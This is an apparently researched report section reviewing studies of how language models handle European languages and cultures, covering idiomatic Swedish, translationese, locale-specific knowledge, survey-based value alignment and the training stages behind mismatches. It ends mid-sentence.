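*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) tracks how models learn to prefer natural Swedish. Each test pairs a better sentence with a worse one and checks which the model assigns a higher probability, as measured by perplexity. The perplexity of a sentence of $N$ tokens is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the sum of negative log probabilities that pre-training minimises.

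A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The sentence with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and guessing would be right half the time.

Some pairs contrast correct sentences with corrupted ones or with mistakes by learners of Swedish. Others contrast a Swedish idiom with a slightly wrong version, often borrowed from English or German. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, so the wrong version has apples and oranges. The hardest pairs come from a popular book about translated Swedish, which sets English-influenced sentences beside more natural ones. Kunz tested AI Sweden's Llama model on the pairs at ten saved stages of its training on Scandinavian text, and once more after instruction tuning on examples that GPT-3.5 had translated from English.

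| What the pairs test | Correct after training on Scandinavian text | Correct after instruction tuning | Training steps needed to reach 95% of the pre-tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words swapped or deleted | 98.6% | 98.2% | 0 |
| Learners' mistakes in word choice | 90.2% | 87.5% | 1,500 |
| Idioms | 94.1% | 88.9% | 3,900 |
| Natural against English-influenced phrasing | 82.1% | 59.7% | 5,325 |

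The zero in the first row means that Meta's original model, trained mainly on English, could already recognise a broken Swedish sentence. A preference for natural phrasing took longest to develop, and instruction tuning then removed most of it, leaving the model only slightly better than chance. Two much smaller models in the same study fell to exactly 50%. The loss came early in the tuning, so a shorter run on the same examples would not have prevented it.

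An obvious possible cause is the use of translated examples. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found that small models trained on machine-translated English picked up grammatical traces of the source language. But Kunz had no comparison model tuned on examples originally written in Swedish, and suggests that the examples' formal, technical style may also have contributed. Later figures suggest that tuning does not always cause this damage. On much the same pairs, Llama 3 with Meta's own instruction tuning did slightly better than its base model (59% against 57%), whereas the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 71% to 60%.

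Those figures come from *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026). The researchers collected 600 lines of film and television dialogue that an older program had translated awkwardly, and had GPT-5 translate them too. The table shows three of GPT-5's sentences with the wording that the Swedish annotators preferred.

| English line | GPT-5's Swedish | More natural Swedish | What is wrong |
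|---|---|---|---|
| I had an old bone to pick with you | Jag hade ett gammalt horn i sidan på dig | Jag hade en oplockad gås med dig | GPT-5 garbles a different idiom, about a horn in the side. Swedes have an unplucked goose with someone. |
| Why don't you go get some sleep? | Varför går du inte och sover lite? | Ska inte du gå och försöka sova lite? | The literal version turns a kind suggestion into a real question. |
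| We're talking murder, here | Vi pratar om mord | Vi talar om mord | *Pratar* is too chatty for a murder inquiry. |

Only the first is plainly wrong. A Swedish subeditor would change the third without thinking, but no spelling or grammar checker would catch it.

An annotator judged the human version better in roughly half of cases, GPT-5's version as good in about 40%, and GPT-5's better in 6%. The lines were deliberately difficult, full of slang and idiom, and each comparison relied on one student's judgement of another student's Swedish. GPT-5 would surely do better on an ordinary news story, which contains less slang.

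### Measuring English influence elsewhere

Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux (2024), in *Exploratory Study on the Impact of English Bias*, had linguists mark up Dutch and French texts by GPT-4 and two smaller models to look for English influence. On average, 16% of the errors and oddities had a clear link to English, though some of the others may have had a link that was harder to see. A more detailed prompt gave better language than a short one.

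Reading for errors misses a subtler effect, in which each sentence is fine but the model uses certain words and constructions too often. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, therefore compared whole collections of text. They had six open models describe 3,722 subjects that have Wikipedia entries in English, French and Chinese, and set the results against the entries. For vocabulary they counted how often each word occurred in the human text ($P$) and in the model's ($Q$), took the average of the two ($M$), and computed

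$$\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\|M)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. The result is zero when humans and model use every word equally often. For syntax they turned each sentence into a tree of which word depends on which, counted the fragments that trees had in common, and checked whether the model's sentences resembled human ones as closely as human ones resembled each other.

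In French, the models' vocabulary differed from human writing by 28.7 to 38.4, compared with 24.3 between two sets of human texts. In English, the best model scored 23.3, practically the same as the human 23.1. In syntax, the models were far from human writers in French (11.3 to 24.2, against 3.2) and about as far in English (13.6 to 22.2, against 3.5), where English influence cannot explain the gap. Guo and colleagues found clear signs of English sentence structure in Chinese output and fainter ones in French. A good part of what sounds foreign in a model's French may therefore come from the way models write in general, not from English.

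In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on European Parliament speeches to distinguish original German, Spanish, Greek and English from human translations, using features such as function words and sentence length. It was right more than 99% of the time in each language. They then applied it to speeches that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 had written directly in each language. Some of the models' text resembled translation in all four languages, but the resemblance was markedly stronger in German, Spanish and Greek than in English. That difference can reasonably be attributed to translation-like habits, and it appears even in German and Spanish, which are among the languages with the most text on the web.

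### Content about America is easier to translate

Translation requires local knowledge as well as language skills, because a translator has to recognise a local politician or a unit of measurement to render it properly. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, tested this with a modified version of FLORES, a standard set of English sentences that translators have put into about 200 languages. They picked 200 sentences full of names and had GPT-5.5 adapt each one to another country while keeping its structure. A person who knew the language and had lived in the country then corrected the result. They did this for 27 locales and had 32 open models translate the original and adapted sentences into English.

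The measure is the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference version:

$$\Delta_{\text{BLEU}} = \text{BLEU}_{\text{localised}} - \text{BLEU}_{\text{original}}$$

For some languages the researchers prepared several versions, so that the language stays the same and only the country changes.

| Language of the sentences | Country they are about | Average change in BLEU |
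|---|---|---|
| German | Germany | 0.0 |
| German | Switzerland | −2.0 |
| Chinese | United States | +0.9 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.0 |
| Chinese | China | −1.5 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.3 |
| Hindi | United States | +1.4 |
| Hindi | India | +1.0 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.3 |

Models translated Chinese sentences about America better than versions about China or Britain. Part of the gap between America and China comes from the difficulty of spelling Chinese names in Latin letters, but British names don't pose that problem. A Chinese speaker who checked the output of ten models found 279 errors in the sentences about Britain, 277 in those about China and 199 in those about America. Numbers and units, such as pounds, accounted for 22 of the errors for Britain and 5 of those for America.

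The American advantage appears mostly in small models. The three largest models that the Chinese speaker checked made a total of 31 errors in the British version, 27 in the Chinese and 31 in the American. Chen and colleagues did not make American versions in any European language, so the effect on Danish or Polish is a guess. GPT-5.5 and a single annotator shaped each version, and may have made some easier than others. The two German rows have the same weakness, but the two-point gap between them is what one would expect if models associate German mostly with Germany.

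### Why translated tests miss both faults

Writing a good test in a small language is expensive, so developers have often machine-translated an English one instead. If a translated test has no questions about a country, it can't show what a model doesn't know about that country. Some test makers remove questions that apply only to America, which makes the test fairer but doesn't add any questions about Sweden, for example. Translated tests are also written in translationese, which resembles the training data of models that learned from translated text. Most of these tests require only a multiple-choice answer or a few words, so they don't measure how well a model writes.

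The three Danish models show how much this can hide. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran them on standard Danish benchmarks as well.

| Test | Base model + tuning | Chat model + tuning | SnakModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning, translated from English | 29.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Question answering, translated from English | 64.4 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| Meaning of Danish proverbs | 49.1 | 57.3 | 71.1 |
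| Danish citizenship test | 58.5 | 55.6 | 71.9 |
| Answers that Danes accepted | 13.9 | 15.0 | 42.4 |

The first two rows give no reason to prefer SnakModel, but the model that Danes preferred scores better on the proverbs and the citizenship test, both of which are Danish in origin. Similarly, models trained on a larger share of French had an advantage on *EIFFEL*, a benchmark of French idioms in context, but standard benchmarks had not shown it.

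Translated tests still have some use. The rankings of the 32 models in *Cultivar* hardly changed when the content moved to another country, with correlations of at least 0.93 for every locale. FLORES would therefore have been good enough for picking a translation model, though two models lost more than eight points on the new sentences, possibly because they had been over-fitted to the old ones. Native tests have faults too. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a newer benchmark of Danish culture, warns that when a test and its answer key circulate online, models have probably seen the answers in training. This concern applies especially to public exams.

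### Large languages, small languages and the newest models

More text helps, but the studies do not support a simple ranking with German and French at the top and Danish or Slovak near the bottom. None of them gives a large and a small European language the same test of both knowledge and style. The German and French results show that hundreds of billions of words are not enough to remove the English influence, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025. In *Cultivar*, models scored only slightly lower on localised sentences in German, Spanish, Polish, Bulgarian and Slovak, and a little over one point lower in Czech.

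Good results in a widely spoken language can also hide poor results for a smaller region that speaks it. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2026) tested 111 models on French expressions. The models did well on expressions from France, but about two thirds did significantly worse on expressions from Quebec. Speakers of Belgian and Swiss French may well face the same problem, as Austrian users do with facts about Germany.

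It is hard to say how far these findings apply to the frontier models of late 2026, because most of the tests above left them out. Kunz excluded the largest commercial systems from the Sweden test, and *DaKultur* used a model that is now three years old. The closest evidence is encouraging about local knowledge. GPT-5.5 supplied the people, places and institutions for every locale in *Cultivar*, and the annotators kept 70% of its drafts unchanged. The figure was 88% for Poland, 72% for Slovakia, 59% for Germany and 55% for Czechia. This order doesn't follow the size of the language and probably reflects how strict each annotator was. The 70% figure may also overstate the model's knowledge, because annotators who start from a finished draft are inclined to leave it alone, and a model that chooses its own examples can avoid gaps in its knowledge.

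The best evidence on style is still GPT-5's subtitles, although OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The invented words and broken grammar that drew complaints in 2022 have largely disappeared from output in the bigger European languages. The remaining problems are with tone and idiom, which readers notice more over a whole article than in any one sentence.

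## Whose values the answers express, and whose they should

A model can describe Danish institutions accurately and in idiomatic Danish, yet still give answers that reflect views few Danes share. Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, so researchers measure cultural alignment by comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys, and they score the match in several ways.

### Scoring one answer

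The World Values Survey, which covers 120 countries and territories, asks people how justifiable abortion is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Suppose a model answers 9. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compare a model's answer with each respondent's in turn:

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

Here $a_p$ is the person's answer, $a_m$ the model's and $R$ the number of options. A respondent who said 7 would give the model a score of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and one who said 1 would give it 0.2. The model's cultural alignment with a country is the average score over all questions and respondents in that country.

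Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, use a map instead. They take ten survey questions, on subjects such as abortion, homosexuality, God, national pride and trust in other people, and condense the answers into two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (tolerance, participation), and the vertical axis from traditional to secular. Every country has a position $(x_c, y_c)$, and the model's misfit is its distance from that position:

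$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

The two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can have nearly the same coordinates as a country and still give a different answer about abortion from most people there.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) uses a third method, which asks the model to simulate a population instead of giving a single opinion. The prompt, in Danish for example, tells the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. If seven of them favour abortion, one opposes it and two are unclear, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. About 8% of real Danes and close to 40% of Americans oppose abortion, which gives scores of roughly 0.92 and 0.60, so this response is closer to Danish opinion. The researchers repeat this for many topics and calculate how well the model's ranking of the topics matches each country's.

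The first two methods record the view a model gives when pressed for one, while the third records its estimate of what other people think. A model could describe Danish opinion perfectly and still give advice that ignores it.

### From American values to north-western European ones

The University of Copenhagen's early warning about American norms came from *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT 24 questions from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey of work and life values, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect. They asked how the average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person would answer, both in English and in that country's main language. From the answers they calculated six scores per country, for traits such as individualism and acceptance of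 hierarchy, and correlated them with the real population's scores.

The correlation was 0.70 for Americans. For Germans it was −0.66 with English prompts and 0.20 with German ones, and for Spaniards it was 0.26 with English prompts and 0.32 with Spanish ones. Cao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT fitted American culture best and that English prompts reduced the differences between countries in its answers.

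This is weak evidence for such a widely repeated claim. Each correlation is based on six data points, and chance would produce one as strong as the American figure about one time in eight (p = 0.12). Slightly rewording the English prompt lowered the American correlation to 0.41. Every prompt also named a nationality, so the study tested how well ChatGPT could portray Americans and Germans. It provides little evidence about the values ChatGPT expresses when nobody mentions a country.

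To test that default, Tao and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer in English as "an average human being", and compared the results with those of 107 countries and territories. All five models fell among the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra and the Netherlands, and GPT-3.5 to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, and Moldova was among the countries farthest from it, at 4.17. The United States was not among the three closest countries for any of these models.

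On this evidence, the Nordic media executives who worried about American values had less reason to worry than people elsewhere in Europe. A comparison with European survey data supports this. Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians. The match was generally good for Scandinavia and central Europe, and poor for some Balkan and Baltic countries. The results for southern Europe are less clear, although the models matched Catholics less closely than Protestants.

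The distance between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little under half a step on a question with five options. This modest gap did not shrink much when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics.

The models also fitted people better the more educated and financially secure they were, and fitted religious people worse than non-religious ones. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, and Protestants scored 0.05 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Newsroom staff are probably more like the people the models fitted well than their readers are, which would make the slant harder for them to notice.

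### Telling the model which country to speak for

Tao and colleagues also tried a simple remedy by repeating the questions after telling each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to people's real answers for 71% to 81% of countries. The table shows the distances for GPT-4o.

| Country | No country named | Country named |
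|---|---|---|
| Average of 107 countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |

The four European countries in the table are among the five whose results worsened most when the prompt named the country. A country that starts at a distance of 0.20 has almost no room to improve, so some deterioration is unsurprising, but Finland ended up farther from the answers GPT-4o gave as a Finn than the average country had been from the model's default answers. The model may have exaggerated what it took to be typically Finnish or Swiss. Naming the country supplies a missing fact when the question is about the retirement age, but when the question is about values, it encourages the model to impersonate someone from that country.

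Newer models seem to be better at answering as people from a given country would. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models how people in 40 countries would answer the same kind of questions. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed position, though the method differs too much from Tao's for a direct comparison. Their answers lagged several years behind the surveys, captured only part of the change over two decades and rarely reproduced a reversal. If a country's opinion on same-sex marriage has shifted quickly, the models may therefore describe the views its people used to hold.

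Asking a model to answer as a member of a profession does not replace asking it to answer as someone from a particular country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer Tao's questions as members of 234 occupations. The models' answers were more secular for accountants and security analysts and more traditional for pastors, but most occupational fields stayed in or near the Western part of the map, with a dense cluster around Protestant Europe. A system prompt that begins "You are an experienced editor" is therefore unlikely to move a model's values to those typical of Bulgaria.

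### Better Danish, closer values?

If models learned a culture's values along with its language, a model would match Danish values more closely as its Danish improved. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with nine models from three families: Google's Gemma, the openly documented OLMo and OpenAI's older "turbo" models. They compared each model's scores on language benchmarks with its cultural alignment, and checked whether its answers were closer to local or American values.

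| Language | Models closer to American than to local values | Effect of better language skills: Gemma | OLMo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 1 of 9 | closer to local values | closer | no clear effect |
| Dutch | 0 of 9 | closer | closer | no clear effect |
| English | 9 of 9 | closer | no clear effect | less close |
| Portuguese | 9 of 9 | closer | no clear effect | less close |

Better skills in a language went with values closer to those of its speakers in every language for Gemma, in two for OLMo and in none for OpenAI's models. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a model needs some command of a language to reflect its speakers' values, but that beyond a certain point the preferences of developers and raters matter more. Their experiment could not test this explanation.

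The second column is more surprising. In Danish and Dutch, the models imagined publics that resembled Danes and Dutch people more than Americans, with one exception. The researchers suggest that this is because Danish and Dutch each belong mainly to one country, while text in English and Portuguese comes from several. Two languages of each kind are too few to establish this, but the explanation fits the evidence on facts, where the language of the question also helped models settle on a country. If it is correct, models may represent Austrians and Swiss less well, because they share their languages with other countries.

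None of the models matched any population very well. The highest correlations between a model and a population were around 0.7, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, because people in different countries agree about a good deal. The models' answers also varied more between repetitions of the same question than human answers did between resampled groups of respondents, which by itself lowers the score.

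### What models advise

People ask chatbots what to do about a marriage or a job, but few ask them to rate abortion from 1 to 10. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a degree that one's parents chose and paid for. The audit covered ten countries, with prompts in English or the local language and with or without a sentence such as "I am from Germany". Two other models rated the 840 responses from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark for each country, derived from the World Values Survey, from the ratings.

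The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. Germany and Russia were the only European countries in the audit. The gap was +0.68 for Germany, and the audit's tables imply about +1.2 for Russia. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the benchmark (−0.43), which the audit attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded.

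The benchmark is not reliable enough to support that conclusion. On four of the ten dilemmas it puts Japan at 5.00, the top of the scale, so no response could score as more individualist than the Japanese average. An average of exactly 5.00 would require every respondent to have given the most extreme answer, which suggests an error in converting the survey answers. The audit reran the Japanese result without three of the dilemmas, but it kept two of the four scored at 5.00. Some of the survey question numbers it lists also appear not to match their topics.

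More generally, the audit subtracts a survey average from a rating that another model gave to a page of advice, and a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. In the audit, advice given in English, with no country named, scored about 0.65 above the American benchmark, nearly the same as the German gap. Either the advice is more individualist than Americans are, or the two scales are not equivalent.

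The pattern across topics is more reliable, because it depends less on the benchmark's exact level. The models' answers favoured personal choice most strongly on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage. They were more cautious than the benchmark only about contradicting a manager. All three models favoured personal autonomy on nearly every topic, with an average autonomy rating of about 4.5 out of 5. This outlook is recognisable, but the audit does not reliably measure how far it differs from that of Germans, let alone Danes or Poles.

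### Wording, refusals and safe answers

Survey scores look more exact than they are. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put Tao's ten questions to twelve models, most of them small, and varied the wording and the tone of the instructions. For each model and question they calculated a ratio of noise to signal:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

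The numerator is the variation between repeated runs ($\sigma_{\text{seed}}$) plus the variation between rewordings ($\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$), and the denominator is the spread of average answers across the twelve models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 42% of cases, and the question on abortion was the least reliable. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model 2.4 units on the map, which is as far apart as some countries are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

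The Western lean still held, with every model that answered enough questions falling in the self-expression half of the map, including several made in China. The ratio is also a harsh test of that lean, because its denominator shrinks when models agree with one another, so even slight noise counts as failure. The noise casts much more doubt on fine distinctions, such as whether GPT-4o's answers are closer to Finland's or the Netherlands', than on the contrast between the Netherlands and Moldova.

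Some models refuse to answer the questions that best distinguish one country from another. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on abortion and homosexuality in all thirty wordings, and Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map.

Other models choose the middle of the scale, which the scoring favors. Under Wightman's formula, a 3 on a five-option question scores at least 0.6 regardless of whose answer it is compared with, while a 5 can score as low as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to pick the midpoint, and they had the two highest overall scores of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues checked that such habits do not explain the main differences between countries, but a model's high score may still reflect cautious answering more than similarity to Europeans' values.

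A larger doubt is whether a model's questionnaire answers predict what it writes when it drafts an article or answers a reader. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with how they behave, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a language model, which may also have been trained on the survey's published results. *The Culture Within* gives a reason to take the warning seriously, since the models it tested favoured the norms of English-speaking countries much more when they wrote freely than when they picked from a list. If that holds more widely, questionnaires understate the mismatch in open-ended writing. But much newsroom writing, such as a report on a road closure, leaves little room for values.

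### What a model should be fitted to

On all these measures, a model scores better the closer its answers are to a country's average. Whether closer is better depends on whose values a model should express, and no survey can settle that.

The case for fitting answers to the national majority's values is partly democratic. Millions of people in a country use the same few assistants, and a foreign company has no mandate to nudge all their views in one direction. Tao and colleagues worry that people who write with a model's help may convey opinions that are not their own. A national target is also practical because researchers can measure it.

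However, an average can misrepresent nearly everyone. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 on abortion and half answer 10. A model that answers 5 gets 0.6 from the first group and 0.5 from the second, an average of 0.55. A model that answers 10 gets 0.1 and 1.0, which also averages 0.55. A model that agrees with nobody therefore gets the same score as one that fully agrees with half the population. Wightman and colleagues similarly point out that a majority profile disregards minorities, including those that no census category captures. In their data, country and fifteen social characteristics together explained between 28% and 43% of the differences in how well a model fitted individuals. A model that infers someone's opinions from their Bulgarian address is stereotyping and will often be wrong.

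Universal rights also limit how closely a model should match local opinion. A good part of the models' poor fit in some countries may come from questions about gender equality and homosexuality, on which most of the models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. In a country where most people disapproved of homosexuality, a model fitted to the majority would pass that disapproval on to a gay teenager who asked for advice. Rights exist to protect people from majorities, so developers should not try to close all of the gap in alignment scores between Sweden and Bulgaria, and a lower score does not always mean a worse model. Deciding where rights end and ordinary disagreement begins is difficult because the companies that make the decision are mostly in California.

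Fitting answers to the values of a language community does not require knowing where a user lives. This works tolerably for Danish, but for German or Portuguese it favours the largest country where the language is spoken, and for a Russian-speaking family in Riga it may reflect the values of Russia rather than Latvia. It also assumes that people who share a language share moral values.

Individual users can state what matters to them, and a model that answers accordingly does not need to rely on stereotypes. This seems right for a diet plan or a family quarrel, within the limits that rights impose. Taken further, it becomes flattery, with the model repeating each user's opinions in better prose. It also suits journalism poorly, because reporters write for other people, and two reporters at the same paper could get opposite framings of the same strike.

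The remaining option is for the publication to set the values. A newspaper has an editor who is responsible for what it prints. It usually also has a code of conduct and sometimes a declared political line, which it can write down for a model. No population survey covers professional norms such as restraint in naming suspects, so a national target would miss them. The objection is that this option weakens editorial independence. A tool that drafts everything in the house view makes it harder for a reporter to depart from that view, and an owner could change the line with one edit to a system prompt that readers never see. But the alternative is for the supplier to choose the values, which is worse for independence. This option is not available to most users, because a public chatbot has no publication behind it.

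### A newsroom in Zurich

A German-language newsroom in Zurich might use a model to draft an explainer before a referendum. Fitting the model to the language would make it mostly reflect Germany, which hardly ever holds national referendums. Fitting it to Switzerland would pool German, French and Italian speakers, who often vote differently. In 1992, when the country narrowly rejected joining the European Economic Area, the French-speaking cantons voted in favour and most German-speaking ones against. Naming Switzerland in the prompt might also make the fit worse, as it did with GPT-4o.

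Even a perfect model of German-speaking Swiss opinion would not solve the problem. The liberal-conservative *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and the left-wing weekly *WOZ* are both published in Zurich, in the same language and under the same laws, so the locale does not indicate which of them the model is writing for. It is sensible for the locale to determine the facts and the spelling (the Swiss write *ss* where Germans write *ß*) and for the publication to determine the stance. Before a vote, most editors would want the explainer to take no stance.

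### Abortion in Poland

Poland is a harder case because the disagreement over abortion runs through the whole country. In 2020 its Constitutional Tribunal struck down severe foetal defects as a legal ground for abortion. Nearly all legal abortions had been performed on that ground, and the ruling set off some of the largest protests since the end of communism. A national average would hide this division, and writing in Polish doesn't indicate which side a user is on. Human rights law only partly settles the question. In *A, B and C v Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to private life does not include a right to abortion, although it has ruled against Poland over access to abortions that were legal.

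In news writing, values show in the choice of words. A Catholic weekly may write "unborn child" and a liberal daily "foetus", and each can instruct a model to use its preferred term. The Polish Press Agency, which sells copy to both, cannot adopt either side's vocabulary. The best course for an agency, and probably for a public chatbot too, is to state the law exactly, report how opinion divides, and attribute loaded terms to the people who use them. Some on each side will object, with some justification, that this treats a fundamental right as one opinion among several.

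If researchers asked such a model to rate abortion from 1 to 10 in a survey of the kind described here, it would explain the disagreement and decline to pick a number. The researchers would record a missing answer and give the model no credit for the explanation.

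## Which training stages and developer choices cause the mismatch

Advocates of national models usually blame pre-training for poor regional fit, but post-training and the developer's content rules could also cause it. The best evidence for telling these causes apart comes from researchers who change one training stage or compare copies of a model saved before and after a stage. They have to use open models, most of them small, because the leading companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models.

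### From English text to a French answer

Models store French and English knowledge largely together. According to earlier research summarised in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025), a model converts a question into an internal form that languages largely share and that is often closest to English, then converts the result back into the user's language. When someone asks in French for "le numéro d'urgence", the middle layers of the network represent the idea of an emergency number, and English text has most influenced what they associate with it. If the strongest association is 911, the last layers write a French sentence giving that number.

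Sharing between languages is mostly useful, because it lets a Slovak ask about a chemical process that appears only in the model's English training data. But it also carries associations into languages where they don't belong. *Lost in Translation* (2023), from the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, gives the example of a model that links the word "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, *uso*, can be an insult.

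Word splitting adds to the advantage of English. Before training, the developer builds a vocabulary of tokens, typically by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Danish compound such as *folketingsvalg* (parliamentary election) may take several. The model then has to learn the Danish word from fragments and from fewer examples. Words that French and English spell alike, such as *constitution*, can share a token, so English text will have shaped most of what the model associates with it. This may partly explain why a model in the LocQA test answered a French question about "the constitution" with the American date, but the test did not examine word splitting, and its effect may be small.

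Research on an early OpenAI model provides more direct evidence that pre-training alone can cause the mismatch. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examines a 2021 version of GPT-3 that had almost no post-training. The researchers asked it to summarise laws, political speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. Its summaries repeatedly changed the values in the originals, as with Australia's firearm policy, and sometimes inverted them. Because the researchers interpreted the summaries themselves, the article is better evidence of what kinds of change can occur than of how common they are.

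More text in other languages would not necessarily be neutral either. Fortune (2026) reported that scholars at American universities queried US-built models in several languages and found them vulnerable to foreign governments' influence when their non-English training text came from sources those governments had shaped.

### What translated examples do to local answers

Han and colleagues tested whether training a model to share more knowledge between languages makes its answers less local. They started from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and used two multiple-choice tests in Spanish, Greek, Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian. One covers academic subjects, where the answer should be the same everywhere. The other covers everyday life, and the researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece" from its questions so that only the language indicated the country.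 For each method they calculated two changes in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{academic}}, \qquad \text{localisation} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{everyday}}$$

The simplest method was ordinary instruction tuning on 6,000 English requests and answers, machine-translated into the six languages. It raised the academic score by 0.9 points on average and slightly lowered the everyday-life score. A second method used the same translations but also rewarded the model for answering in the language of the question and penalised it for answering in another. It gained 1.9 points on academic subjects and lost 3.4 on everyday life. A third method, which pushed the internal representations of translated sentences closer together, gained 2.3 points on academic subjects but also made the local answers worse.

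The second result suggests that good Greek is not a reliable sign of regional fit. Translated pairs teach a model to give the same answer to a question in Greek as in English, which suits chemistry questions but not questions about school holidays. About 40% of the everyday questions had an American or British answer among the options, and all three trained models chose those answers more often as training went on.

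Some of the lost knowledge was still there. Han and colleagues took the model's internal activations for questions with and without a named country and averaged the difference into a vector $v$. They then added it while the model was answering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \gamma v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and $\gamma$ is the strength of the push. In the instruction-tuned model, the push raised the everyday score from 46.9% to 48.1%. It worked best at layer 28 of 48, while a push towards English helped academic answers most at layer 20. The researchers could therefore apply both at once, which reduced American and British answers by up to four points. None of the trained models fully returned to its starting level, which suggests that training had erased some local knowledge and suppressed the rest.

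These are changes of a few points in one mid-sized model. The experiment also had no version tuned on examples that Greeks or Spaniards wrote themselves, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from translation and how much from tuning of any kind. It does show that a developer can make answers less local after pre-training, without removing any Greek text from the pre-training data.

### A preference for Japan

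When a question doesn't specify a country, a model's default need not be the United States. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and translated them into 23 other languages. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves, then used another model to list the countries in each answer. The models usually chose a country where the question's language is spoken. Among other countries, five of the eight models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and one named both equally.

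| Language of the question | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | counted in the first column |
| French | 56% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Spanish | 66% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| German | 70% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Greek | 70% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Catalan | 72% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The figures for Japan and the United States are mentions per hundred questions, calculated from the study's counts. In English, Japan came up nearly as often as all the English-speaking countries together. The instruction to choose a place makes the test artificial and may discourage lists of countries like those LocQA recorded.

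The more web text a language has, the more countries the models mentioned when questioned in it (rank correlation 0.84). In languages with little text, they mostly mentioned places where the language is spoken. This does not fit well with the idea that a small language gets American answers simply because it is small. However, the study did not check whether answers were true, so local answers in Basque, for example, could still be thin or wrong.

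To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries by normalised entropy:

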